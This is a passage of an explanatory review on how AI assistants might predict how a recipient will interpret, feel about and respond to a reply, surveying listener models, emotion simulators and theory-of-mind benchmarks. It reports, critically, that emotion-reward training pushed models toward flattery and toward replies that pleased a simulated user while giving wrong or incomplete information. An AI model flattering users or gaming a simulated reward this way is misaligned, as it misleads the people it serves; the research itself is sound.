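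| Who guessed | Direct | Reasoned | Direct, then reweighted | Reasoned, then reweighted | Human-written clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.48 | 14.23 | 11.92 | 11.61 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.18 | 12.74 | 9.87 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 12.25 | 7.66 | 6.79 | 9.85 |

When people did the guessing, reasoning alone reduced the error by only slightly more than one point, while reweighting the direct clues reduced it by 3.6 points. This is good evidence that a listener model can help a speaker be understood by people, at least when the message is a number on a scale.

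In one example, the target was 60 on a scale from "short" to "long". Qwen's direct clue was "jeans", which people placed at 84.4. Reweighting replaced it with "novella", which they placed at 49.0. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", got an average guess of 59.

When Qwen did the guessing, however, the same reweighting seemed to reduce the error by 6.7 points, nearly twice the real improvement. Qwen also guessed better from its own reweighted clues than from the human ones, whereas people did better with the human ones. Qwen had written, selected and then judged its clues, and some of those it selected probably relied on associations that Qwen has and most people don't. Guesses by Llama, which had no part in writing the clues, also overstated how well they worked for people, but by less than Qwen's did.

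The formula can only choose among the candidates the system supplies, so it can't choose the question about savings unless that question is on the list. The final division can also give a candidate a high weight even when the whole list is poor. If "brave" and "great idea" were the only candidates, "brave" would receive a weight of 0.97, even though the listener model assigns only a 30 percent probability to the listener hearing doubt in it. A system should therefore check this probability for the winning candidate as well as its weight. In the Wavelength experiment, adding candidates consistently produced better clues, though scoring each one takes additional computation.

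A longer list doesn't help if the model misjudges every item on it. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* gives some idea of how often a model has the same weaknesses as a listener and as a speaker. One of its tasks concerns false presuppositions, where a question takes something untrue for granted, such as "When does your gallery contract end?" to a painter who has none. GPT-4o, an older model, was 56 to 94 percentage points more likely to handle an item correctly in its own writing if it had also judged that item correctly. It therefore misjudged most of the items it wrote badly, and could not reliably catch its own mistakes on this task. On another task, about antipresuppositions (what a speaker implies by not presupposing something), the relationship was mostly negative across models. A separate listener model may avoid some shared errors, but Llama's scores suggest that two language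 models can still agree with each other more than with people.

### Training with a simulated listener

Developers can also use the listener model only during training, so that it doesn't have to run each time the trained model writes something. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an early example, used a listener this way to train models not to sound sure of wrong answers. Mistral-7B, a small, now old model, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of it acted as a listener who didn't know the answer, and accepted or rejected each one based on how confident it sounded.

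The researchers then trained several models to prefer outcomes where the listener accepted a correct answer or rejected a wrong one, and ranked these two equally. Rejecting a correct answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. The speaker therefore had to convey how likely it was to be right, in wording the listener would interpret correctly.

To see whether people would interpret the answers in the same way, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues recruited five annotators and excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew. Out of 79 answers from the original Mistral-7B, the annotators accepted 32 that were wrong, compared with 17 out of 78 from the trained version. The number of correct answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. The sample was small, but the difference in wrong answers was statistically significant. With the simulated listener, the method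 also did better than training on correctness alone, so the listener's reaction provided useful information beyond whether an answer was right.

The training had effects that nobody had included in the examples. Mistral-7B left about 1 percent of the test questions unanswered before training and about 25 percent afterward, when it often wrote that it didn't know. Some correct answers also became rude, such as one that explained its certainty about December 1941 with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A listener that can only accept or reject an answer can't signal that a correct answer is rude.

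The simulated listener also had trouble ignoring its knowledge of the subject when told to, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues removed the answer from the text and left only the phrasing around it. A similar problem could arise with the painter. An assistant that means "brave" as a warning may find the warning obvious even though the painter sees only a compliment.

A year later, Liang and colleagues also used a simulated recipient to train shopping chatbots. Because the ratings were delayed, the training covered what a reply causes as well as how the recipient interprets it.

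### Different readers

A single listener model gives the same forecast for every reader. That forecast can be too certain even for the average reader, as in the Wavelength experiment, where people's guesses varied much more than the models' did. In the invented example, the listener's 0.3 probability of hearing doubt in "brave" could be an average of two groups, one with a probability of 0.05 and the other with 0.55. If the other numbers stay the same, the weight of "brave" should be 0.09 for a reader from the first group and 0.53 for a reader from the second, instead of the 0.38 that the single model gives for both.

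Wu and Cai's rational interlocutor model, which they published in September 2026, makes the forecast depend on the individual. It describes a conversation partner by three parameters:

- identity ($\Pi$), such as age, dialect and relationship, which sets what the partner typically means and which words they typically use for it;
- fidelity ($\Phi$), which is how reliably words and meanings correspond for this partner;
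- knowledge ($\Lambda$), which is how closely the partner's messages keep to what a knowledgeable person of that identity would mean.

To interpret an utterance $u$, a listener weighs each possible message $m$ by

$$P(m \mid u; \Pi, \Phi, \Lambda) \propto P(u \mid m; \Pi, \Phi)\; P(m; \Pi, \Lambda)$$

$P(u \mid m; \Pi, \Phi)$ is the probability that this partner would express $m$ in these words, and $P(m; \Pi, \Lambda)$ is the probability that they would mean $m$ at all. In one experiment, people who heard "the mother gave the candle the daughter" were more likely to assume a missing "to" when the speaker had a strong foreign accent. In the model, low fidelity makes the exact words weaker evidence, so the listener relies more on what is plausible. In Wu and Cai's illustration with two candidate messages, the words favour one of them by about seventy to one when fidelity is 0.92, but by only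 four to one when it is 0.18.

A speaker uses the same description of the partner to choose the words:

$$u^* = \arg\max_u \big[\log P(m \mid u; \Pi, \Phi, \Lambda) + \log P(u; \Pi)\big]$$

This is close to the reweighting formula, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The main difference is that both terms now depend on the partner. $P(u; \Pi)$ covers how easily the speaker thinks of the words and how customary they are with this kind of person. If the painter reads English as a second language, she is less likely to catch a hint, so "risky" becomes a better choice than "brave". But "brave" may be enough if her friends all use it as a polite word for "reckless".

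Under this rule, the speaker adds more detail as fidelity falls, but only down to a certain level. Below that level, each addition helps so little that it isn't worth the effort, and the best choice is the shortest utterance. An assistant that followed the rule exactly could therefore give its briefest replies to the people who understand it least. Wu and Cai expect human speakers to show the same pattern, but they have not yet tested this.

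The painter also has beliefs about who she is talking to, and she may not read a chatbot's words as she would a friend's. In experiments by Rao and colleagues that Wu and Cai review, people were less likely to interpret an out-of-place remark as irony if they believed it came from an artificial companion, although irony remained the most common reading. Another study found that adults drew weaker conclusions from the word "red" in a game like the one above when they thought a four-year-old had sent it. People seem to look for hidden meaning only to the extent that they believe the speaker chose the words for a reason. A listener model that learned from conversations between people might therefore overestimate how often the painter will detect doubt when an assistant uses the word "brave". Wu and Cai expect such differences to change as people come to think more highly of language models.

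The rational interlocutor model is so far a theory that organises earlier findings. Its parameter values are assumptions, and its four main predictions have not yet been tested experimentally. It also treats the three parameters as fixed, leaving how a speaker learns them to other theories. People start from cues such as an accent or a child's voice and revise their impression as the conversation goes on, whereas an assistant often has only a few lines of text.

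### What both sides know they share

Knowledge in Wu and Cai's sense concerns one person, whereas common ground is what speaker and recipient both take to be shared knowledge. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) summarises the standard theory, which goes back to the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues, that something enters common ground only once the participants have given each other enough evidence that they understand and accept it. For example, an assistant that has stored the painter's savings in a user profile might write, "With your cushion, you can afford to try." If she never discussed her savings with it, she may wonder what the assistant means or how it found out.

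Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models do less than people to establish common ground and tend to presume it instead, according to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. *Frame of Reference* (2026) warns of an "illusion of grounding", in which a system acknowledges information plausibly but fails to use it later. When two people repeatedly refer to the same picture, they settle on a short name for it. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) cites a comparison of human and AI pairs in which models that process images systematically failed to shorten their descriptions or reuse ones that had worked.

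Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, draws the stronger conclusion that language models have no common ground at all. In his account, common ground consists of stable facts, including facts about what each person knows and wants. If Anna says "He will come" and Ben replies "We'll set off then", both use such facts to work out who "he" is and when "then" is. Worden argues that language models contain only patterns of words, which look like the product of common ground because they come from conversations between people who had it. Users then assume that the common ground is there, since people readily attribute a mind to anything that can talk to them.

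Worden uses this to explain why models make things up. He says people in a factual conversation share the understanding that they should stick to the truth, and that models lack this understanding. He also claims that a language model can't finish a game of chess without breaking the rules, but he cites no test of this.

In Wavelength, the strongest models predicted people's average guesses well, so text alone seems to be enough to learn associations that most people share, such as how cold early winter is. This is compatible with Worden's account of where word patterns come from. But each clue was separate, and nobody had to keep track of what a particular partner knew.

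Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested this with Concordia, a program in which a language model plays several characters and a game master, who works out what the characters' actions change. In one scene, a character asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both characters know about it, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window opens despite the broken handle.

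Lombardi and Lenci used 200 simulations in five versions that differed in who knew what. They asked the model to choose the listener's next action from four options rather than say what the question meant, since it might have learned the meaning from similar examples in its training text. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, scored poorly in every version. It did no better when the prompt explicitly stated what the characters knew about each other's knowledge.

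The game master then described the consequences of each action, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well they fitted the scene. Average ratings were no higher than 2.11 out of 5. Concordia's procedure was part of the problem, because it condensed each action into a short statement before working out its effects. In one case the statement left out a character's belief.

The model failed to use beliefs that were in its prompt, which fits Worden's argument. But Lombardi and Lenci tested only one small model, and they scored it against the answers they expected, without reporting how people did on the same scenes. The result is a reason to doubt that this model could predict how a listener would understand a remark, but it is much weaker evidence about language models in general.

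Other evidence strongly suggests that models contain more than patterns of words. In Anthropic's experiment with the spider and the ant, Claude evidently used an intermediate result that it never wrote down, and that result worked much like a fact. The experiment does not show that a model can keep such facts stable through a long conversation or track which ones the user also knows.

Worden doubts this because, he argues, nobody can give a manageable theory of a network with billions of connections, so nobody can prove that it will keep its facts stable. Even if he is right, the lack of a proof does not show that the network lacks the facts. The studies of grounding support the more modest claim that models often have the relevant information but assume without checking that it is shared.

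As a remedy, Worden proposes a separate module, written as conventional software, that would record the common ground and block replies that conflict with it. The module would have to translate everything the user and the model write into explicit facts, which he calls a challenging research problem. For "That's a brave decision", it would have to record whether the assistant had just expressed doubt and whether the painter had noticed. It would therefore need a good model of the listener before it could keep its record.

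## Predicting the recipient's feelings and state of mind

An assistant that could predict exactly how the painter will interpret "That's a brave decision" would still need more information to predict how she will feel. One person who hears doubt in the sentence may shrug it off, while another may lie awake over it. To predict each person's reaction, the assistant would have to infer what they believe, want, intend and know, and how they already feel. Psychologists call the ability to make these inferences theory of mind.

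The assistant has little evidence of the painter's state of mind. A friend across the table could see her face and hear whether her voice shook, but the assistant has only her short message, any earlier ones and perhaps a stored profile. "I've decided to quit my job and live off my paintings" states an intention and a wish but doesn't show whether she believes the paintings will sell. "Thoughts?" could come from someone who wants approval or who hopes to be talked out of it.

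### How a judgement becomes a feeling

Appraisal theory explains why the same event can produce different feelings in different people. The psychologist Richard Lazarus, who developed the theory and set it out at length in 1991, argued that an emotion follows from how a person judges an event against their own goals. They judge whether the event matters to something they want, whether it helps or harms it, who is responsible, whether they can cope, and whether things will get better or worse. For example, harm caused by somebody else tends to produce anger, while an uncertain threat that the person doubts they can handle tends to produce anxiety.

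Robert Zajonc objected in 1980 that feelings can arise before any appraisal. Lazarus replied that appraisals can be fast and unconscious. The objection has less force for written replies, because the recipient has to understand a sentence before its content can please or hurt them.

Applied to the two candidate replies, the theory gives something like this:

| Candidate reply | Confident user with two years of savings | Frightened user with two months of savings |
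|---|---|---|
| "That's a brave decision" | She wants recognition and gets it, so she feels proud. | The word "brave" confirms that there is a danger, and she doubts she can cope with it. She becomes more anxious. |
| "How many months of expenses have you saved?" | She has already solved this problem, so the question offers her nothing. She may feel slightly patronised. | The question alarms her at first, but it also turns a vague fear into something she can work on, which may bring relief. |

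These are plausible guesses, and the theory allows others. If the frightened user mainly wants to hear at that moment that somebody believes in her, "brave" might be what she needs. In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example of two people whose presentations have gone badly. "Don't be too hard on yourself" may encourage a resilient person, while a perfectionist may feel that it belittles her sense of responsibility.

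In the five-step chain, the probability of a feeling was $P(f \mid i, c)$. The two users in the table could share an interpretation $i$ and still feel differently because their goals and resources, which are part of the context $c$, differ. A system that predicts feelings from the wording alone leaves out most of the information it needs according to appraisal theory.

### What theory-of-mind tests show

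In a typical theory-of-mind test, a model reads a story and answers questions about what a character believes, wants or feels. *Beyond Large Language Models* (Wang and Tong, October 2026) reports results on two tests that are closer to a conversation. In DynToM, the model has to track how characters' mental states change over a series of events. In RecToM, it reads dialogues in which one person recommends something to another, and predicts what either of them will do next. Gemini-3.8-Flash, one of Google's lighter models, scored highest of the four general-purpose models, with 84 percent on DynToM and 90 percent on RecToM.

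However, its accuracy was only 44 percent on the DynToM questions about why a mental state changed. It could often identify a character's feeling but not its cause. Predicting how a reply will affect someone's feeling requires knowing the cause. An assistant that can tell the painter is anxious, but not why, has no basis for predicting which reply would calm her.

A model may also identify a mental state correctly and then fail to act on it. In Lombardi and Lenci's scenes, GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong actions even when the prompt spelled out what the characters knew. In *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap inside three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small and now old. They recorded each model's activations while it read real negotiations over food, water and firewood, and trained a second model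 to answer questions about the negotiators from those activations. For the largest Llama model, the second model identified one negotiator's priorities in 62 percent of cases and the other's in 70 percent, but got both right in only 46 percent. A linear probe got both right in 4 percent at best, so the information was present but hard to extract.

Jafari and colleagues then altered the activations so that they represented beliefs, desires and intentions more clearly. Other language models compared replies generated with and without this change, using what a person had actually written as the standard. The replies generated with the change won 67 percent of the comparisons for the 3-billion-parameter model and 63 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the models don't normally make full use of what they represent about people, though the procedure may also have added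 information.

Wang and Tong propose a system, the Mental World Model, that works through the missing steps explicitly. Given an event, a language model suggests a few ways in which a particular person might see it, usually no more than three, and the system assigns a probability to each. For each of these branches it derives the person's thoughts, scores 40 mental factors and predicts what the person will do. It combines the branches only at the end:

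$$P(A_j) = \sum_{b} a_b\, P(A_j \mid O_b, T_b, \tilde{s}_b)$$

$A_j$ is a possible action and $a_b$ is the probability of branch $b$. $O_b$ is the event as the person sees it in that branch, $T_b$ is what they think about it, and $\tilde{s}_b$ is their mental state. Keeping the branches separate is sensible because if a painter might be either proud or anxious, averaging the two states would give mild contentment, which matches neither.

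The mental state also carries traces of earlier events. An event of importance $\theta$ (between 0 and 1) that happened $d$ days ago has the weight

$$w = \theta\, e^{-d/(3 + 57\theta)}$$

If a gallery rejected the painter 30 days ago and this mattered to her as much as anything could, the rejection has a weight of 0.61. A snub with an importance of 0.1 on the same day has a weight of only 0.003. The past can determine at most half of the current state.

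The Mental World Model scored 96 percent on DynToM, 97.5 percent on DynToM's "why" questions and 94 percent on RecToM. Wang and Tong compared it with four general-purpose models, none of them a current flagship, and with five methods for prompting language models to reason about minds. Their system runs on a language model they do not name, so some of its advantage could come from that model rather than the architecture.

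They tested versions of the system with parts removed. Without the components that represent how the person sees themselves and the event, accuracy on one of their own datasets fell from 95 to 62 percent. But Gemini-3.8-Flash reached 73.8 percent on that dataset without any of the system's components, so the drop may show only that the system works badly with a part missing.

The abstract also reports larger gains than the main comparisons support. It gives improvements of 28.7 percentage points for predicting mental states and behaviour and 16.6 for inferring hidden mental states, but the gaps to the best competing model were 21.2 and 11.7 points. These results come from datasets that Wang and Tong built themselves, where a prediction counts as correct if it matches a reference answer, not a feeling that somebody reported.

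### Simulating a user's feelings

An emotion simulator has to produce a reaction to whatever the assistant writes next, whereas a theory-of-mind test usually ends with an answer about a character. EmoHarbor simulates the user with three components. The thinker reads the user's profile, the conversation and the latest reply, then writes down how the user interprets the reply, how they feel and what they now want. The talker turns this into the user's next message. When the conversation ends, the evaluator reads everything, including the private thoughts, and rates the assistant from 1 to 5 on ten scales, such as empathy and mood improvement.

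The assistant receives only the messages. After "That's a brave decision", the thinker might record that the painter feels alone with her problem, while the talker writes "OK, thanks." A simulator without private thoughts would have to infer her disappointment from "OK, thanks" alone.

Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, as thinker and talker, and Qwen3-235B as evaluator. They tested 20 models on 100 user profiles based on questionnaires that real people filled in. Qwen3-235B scored highest, at 4.13, just ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro at 4.12. Ye and colleagues suggest that Qwen benefited from its training in Chinese, the main language of the study, but it was also the evaluator and may have favoured its own style.

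The researchers conclude that models are good at general empathy but consistently fail to adapt to the individual. GPT-4o scored 3.70 for empathy and 2.79 for how well its replies suited the user. GPT-5 scored 3.66 and 3.80, so the failure is common but not universal.

A simpler simulator reduces the user's feelings to one number between 0 and 100. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a personality, a backstory, a goal and a hidden intention. Before the conversation starts, a language model writes rules for how this character will react to different kinds of response, so the simulated feelings partly follow a script. After every reply, the model reasons about how the user's feelings have changed, updates the number and writes the user's next message.

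Zhang and colleagues report that the final number has a correlation of 0.82 with scores on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure how well a client feels a counsellor understands them. No human clients filled in the questionnaire. The model DeepSeek-V3 used it to score the simulated users' thoughts, and by default DeepSeek-V3 had also played those users. The correlation shows that the simulator's numbers are consistent with its own written thoughts, but it is little evidence about people.

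In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this score to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. The model talked with simulated users in 500 scenarios, and its reward was the user's final emotion score divided by 100. Its average score on Zhang and colleagues' test rose from 13.3 to 79.2 when it wrote out its thoughts before each reply, and to 61.7 when it didn't. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. Wang and colleagues cite the questionnaire result as evidence that the score reflects real feelings.

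The choice of simulated user made a large difference. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model with users who were more reserved and harder to please. The version that wrote out its thoughts then scored 66.4 on the ordinary test. Even on a test with demanding users, it scored only 44.7, against 59.6 for the version trained with ordinary users. The researchers suggest that demanding users give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. Training also made praise and expressions of empathy much more frequent, while advice remained rare. Such a model would probably be quicker to praise the painter's courage than to ask about her savings, and this tendency can turn into flattery.

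A single number can't separate a user who has calmed down from one who has come to trust the assistant. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, therefore track two, negative emotion and the quality of the relationship, each from 0 to 100. The first stands mostly for anger in scenes of conflict and for sadness in scenes of comfort, and the second covers trust and willingness to keep talking. The simulator updates both after every reply. Each scenario also has a starting value, a realistic success value and a failure value for both numbers. If a number $x$ ends up closer to success than it started, its score is

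$$\frac{x_{\text{final}} - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{success}} - x_{\text{start}}}$$

If it moves towards failure, the failure value replaces the success value and the score becomes negative. Scores cannot go above 1 or below −1.

Suppose the painter comes back angry because the assistant encouraged her and she is now short of rent. In this invented example, her negative emotion starts at 80, with success at 30 and failure at 100. Her relationship with the assistant starts at 10, with success at 50 and failure at 0. After a soothing but evasive conversation, her negative emotion is at 55 and the relationship is at 5. She is calmer but trusts the assistant less, so the emotion score is 0.5, the relationship score is −0.5, and the total with equal weights is zero.

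Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models on 213 scenarios, with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 23.0 on a scale where 100 is full success, and GPT-5.4 followed with 21.4. Every model scored below zero in scenarios where the user pressed it to give up a boundary, which means the user ended up more upset or less trusting overall. The ranking was similar when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user, except that each of the two models ranked higher when it was also the simulator. Qwen3-Max came third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek.

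People also checked the ranking by talking to two unnamed models in the same scenario and choosing the one that handled it better. They made over 4,000 such choices. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek's, leaving out each simulator's own model. The rankings still differed notably for some models, such as Gemini-3-Flash, which people ranked second and Qwen3-Max ranked eighth. Sampled conversations suggested that people liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together" more than the simulators did. These choices support using the simulators to judge which model is better, but nobody checked whether a particular reply should have lowered a user's anger by, say, ten points.

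The updates after each reply were useful for training. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small model, for both the final result and the change after each reply, its score rose from −22.4 to 22.4. Rewarding only the final result raised the score to just −4.9, presumably because that reward didn't indicate which replies had helped. The model trained with both rewards scored 16.6 when DeepSeek played the user, so part of the improvement was specific to the simulator used in training.

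### Comparing the feelings that different replies would produce

Crediting a reply with every change in the user's mood can still be misleading, because a user who has just won a prize may stay cheerful whatever the assistant writes. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, avoid this with a measure they call emotion advantage. Their system helps people with tasks such as making bookings. During training it writes several replies to the same message, and a user simulator predicts the emotion that each would produce. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. If $v_k$ is the value for reply $k$, its emotion advantage is

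$$A_k = \frac{v_k - \bar{v}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average over all the replies and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose the painter has had a terrible day. Three candidate replies would leave her upset and the fourth would leave her neutral, so the values are −1, −1, −1 and 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the fourth reply an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The system learns to prefer the fourth reply although it cheers nobody up. If all four replies produced the same emotion, the system would discard the example, since the choice of words made no difference.

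This simulator comes closest of those described here to what forecasting effects requires, because it holds the context fixed and changes only the reply. But the three emotion values are crude, and the result depends on the simulator being right about each reply.

Feng and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a small and now old model. When they added training on emotion advantage alone, simulated user sentiment rose from 0.327 for the basic system to 0.404 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the share of completed tasks fell from 54.4 to 49.0 percent. Some replies apparently pleased the simulated user even though they contained wrong or incomplete information. A version also trained on task success completed 58.0 percent of tasks, with sentiment at 0.352.

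### Predicted feelings and reported feelings

Feng and colleagues then had real people use the system and say how they felt afterwards. The combined version averaged 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the basic version and 3.86 for an older emotion-aware system. They report a statistically significant difference only from the older system. The combined version also differed from the basic one in ways other than its emotion reward, so the extra 0.17 points, even if real, might have come from completing more tasks. It also asked clarifying questions in 73 percent of conversations, up from 53 percent, which recalls the painter's case.

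This is self-reported emotion after replies written by an AI, but the study did not compare each person's report with a prediction for that person. Ye and colleagues came closer. They had 50 people discuss a real personal problem with up to five models and rate each conversation afterwards, which produced 183 usable conversations. Language models then rated the same conversations on the same scales. The table gives the correlations between Qwen3-235B's ratings and those of the users:

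| What Qwen3-235B saw | Mood improvement | Problem resolution | Suitability of replies | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| The conversation and the user's profile | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus simulated thoughts and feelings | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The simulated thoughts made the ratings more accurate, which is some evidence that the thinker captures something real about the user. But a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37 percent of the variation in how much people thought their mood had improved. The task was also easier than forecasting, because Qwen3-235B could read how the user had responded to each reply, while an assistant about to send "That's a brave decision" doesn't yet have the painter's answer.

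Even recognising what a person already feels is hard. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked writers to label the emotions in their own texts, then compared these labels with guesses by other people and by language models. Both had serious shortcomings, though the models did better than people in nearly every comparison. An assistant may therefore judge the painter's feelings from her message at least as well as a stranger would, but still get them wrong.

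Part of the problem is that emotion datasets often record what observers perceive. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' labels and tested them against speakers' own reports. The agreement coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for none, was about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and about 0 for activation (how calm or agitated the person is). When the content mattered personally to the speaker, agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. That is encouraging for a message about quitting a job, but whether the painter is calm or agitated could matter just as much, since it may affect whether she resigns on Monday.

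These studies don't test the forecast itself. Researchers could do so by having an assistant draft two replies to each user and predict how the user would feel after reading each one. They would then send one reply at random and ask the user how they felt. The choice has to be random because each user reacts to only one reply, so researchers must compare different users. If the assistant chose, it might send the gentler reply mostly to people who were already upset, which would skew the comparison.

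### The average reader and this reader

Evidence that people like AI replies usually concerns readers in general. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts in which people asked for support. Independent raters gave replies from three older language models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, and gave replies from people with a background in psychology an average of 3.71. The raters had not written the posts, so their scores show that the replies sound empathic to an onlooker. The person who asked for help may have felt differently.

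As with interpretation, a correct average can still lead to the wrong reply for an individual. Suppose that 70 percent of the people who send the painter's message are confident and 30 percent are frightened, and that the two candidate replies would make them feel as follows, on a scale from −1 to 1. The numbers are invented:

| Candidate reply | Confident user | Frightened user | Average over all users |
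|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a brave decision" | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.38 |
| "How many months of expenses have you saved?" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.19 |

An assistant that chose the reply with the better average would call everyone brave and make 30 percent of them feel worse. A simulator could predict both averages perfectly without revealing the problem. (Whether the assistant should choose the more pleasant reply at all is a separate issue.)

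The assistant can do better without being certain whether the painter is frightened. If $p$ is the probability that she is, the expected feeling is $0.8 - 1.4p$ after the first reply and $0.1 + 0.3p$ after the second, so the second reply, the question, is better once $p$ exceeds 0.41. If the assistant's initial estimate of $p$ is 0.3, a modest clue would be enough to change its choice, such as an earlier message in which she mentioned sleeping badly.

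Demographic details about a person may help a model less than information about their problem and goals. Li and colleagues found that giving language models the writer's demographic details improved their guesses only marginally. Ye and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a profile that also covered the user's personality, problem and goals. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with appraisal theory, in which age and occupation matter mainly through what they reveal about someone's goals and ability to cope.

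Most users never fill in such a profile, and an assistant that guesses their goals from a few lines may just assume they want what the average user wants. It can also ask them. The painter's answer to the question about savings would help show which of the two users she is, a benefit that the table leaves out.

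## Predicting what the recipient will say and do next

If the assistant asks the painter how many months of expenses she has saved, she might name a figure, change the subject or close the app. If it calls her decision brave, she might thank it and hand in her notice on Monday. The assistant will see her next message if she sends one, but it won't see whether she resigns.

Most of the research here concerns what the recipient will say, because a language model can write the recipient's messages itself. The model answers a candidate reply as the recipient might, then continues the conversation from there. Researchers call this lookahead, and each simulated continuation a rollout.

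### Rehearsing conversations during training

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, used lookahead to train a system called ToMAgent. It learns from role-play scenarios in which two characters have goals that may conflict. In one of them, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The procedure has five steps:

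1. The model reads the scenario and the first few turns, then writes two hypotheses about what the characters believe, want, intend, feel or know.
2. For each hypothesis it writes two possible next lines, which gives four candidates.
3. A second model plays the other character, and the conversation continues from each candidate for up to four more turns.
4. A third model reads each conversation and scores, from 0 to 10, how far each character reached their goal. The candidate's score is the average of the two.
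5. The researchers keep every candidate that scores at least 9, or the best one if none reaches 9. They finetune the model on these lines and the hypotheses behind them.

Because the two friends' scores are averaged, a line that gets one friend the blanket (10) but leaves the other freezing (2) scores 6, less than a compromise that scores 8 for each.

One hypothesis about the painter might be that she wants approval for a plan she has already made, and the other that she is frightened and hopes someone will slow her down. The first could lead to "That's a brave decision" and the second to the question about savings. The scenario states what the campers want, but the assistant would have to guess what the painter wants before it could score anything.

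Once trained, ToMAgent writes a hypothesis and then a reply without simulating anything, which makes it another case of amortisation. Hwang and colleagues tested it on Sotopia, a benchmark of 90 such scenarios, 14 of them especially hard. GPT-5-mini judged how far the characters reached their goals (0 to 10) and what the conversation did to their relationship (−5 to 5). These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model:

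| Version | Goal, all scenarios | Relationship, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios | Relationship, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.26 | 2.07 | 5.26 | 0.58 |
| Original, told to write mental states first | 7.30 | 2.47 | 5.86 | 2.17 |
| Trained on the lines only | 7.43 | 2.42 | 5.70 | 1.36 |
| Trained on the mental states only | 7.46 | 2.73 | 6.30 | 2.40 |
| ToMAgent (trained on both) | 7.67 | 2.70 | 6.32 | 2.33 |

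In the hard scenarios, most of the improvement in relationships came from telling the original model to write down mental states. None of these versions was trained on randomly chosen candidates, so the comparison can't show how much the lookahead contributed.

The partners were also simulated, and in the table both characters run on the same version of the model. Using the same version for both seems to matter a great deal. In the hard scenarios, ToMAgent's average goal score was 0.46 points above that of the original model with mental states. When Hwang and colleagues instead paired each of them with partners that, like the painter, had no such training, the gap was 0.29 points with a partner of 3 billion parameters and 0.03 with partners of 14 and 32 billion. Repeated runs of the judge varied by about 0.13, so a gap of 0.03 is negligible.

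Simulating more turns did not steadily improve the results. With a smaller version of Qwen, the average score was 4.01 for four turns, 4.24 for six and 4.06 for eight. One possible reason is that errors build up. If each simulated turn had a 90 percent chance of staying close to what the real person would say, a four-turn simulation would stay close throughout 66 percent of the time, and an eight-turn simulation 43 percent of the time.

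The training changed how the model behaved over long conversations. The original model often repeated the same argument, and its goal score fell as the researchers allowed more turns, while ToMAgent's rose. ToMAgent offered more compromises, and its hypotheses dealt more with intentions and less with emotions. That shift seems sensible for predicting actions, since whether the painter has already arranged to see her boss on Monday is probably a better guide to what she will do that day than her mood is.

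### Looking ahead before sending

A system can also look ahead each time it answers. An early example helped people choose their own words. In 2023, Liu, Yen and colleagues, in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 suggest advice for a situation, write candidate messages that followed different combinations of the advice, and play the audiences that mattered. For the launch of a new phone, these included customers and journalists. Each audience compared the candidates two at a time. In the version that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, the system chooses the candidate $c$ with the highest total

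$$\sum_{c' \neq c} \sum_{a} w_a \cdot \text{compare}(a, c, c')$$

where $w_a$ is the importance of audience $a$, and the comparison counts 1 if that audience prefers $c$ to the rival $c'$, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 also set the importance of each audience.

The researchers then had 652 people rate the messages from 0 to 10. The chosen messages averaged 6.42, compared with 5.60 for messages that GPT-4 wrote directly and 5.88 for those it wrote after reasoning step by step. The researchers claim that the chosen messages scored higher than the direct ones in all eight scenarios, but by their own figures the chosen message scored lower in two, which involved a barista hoping for a tip and a young man trying to get matches on a dating app.

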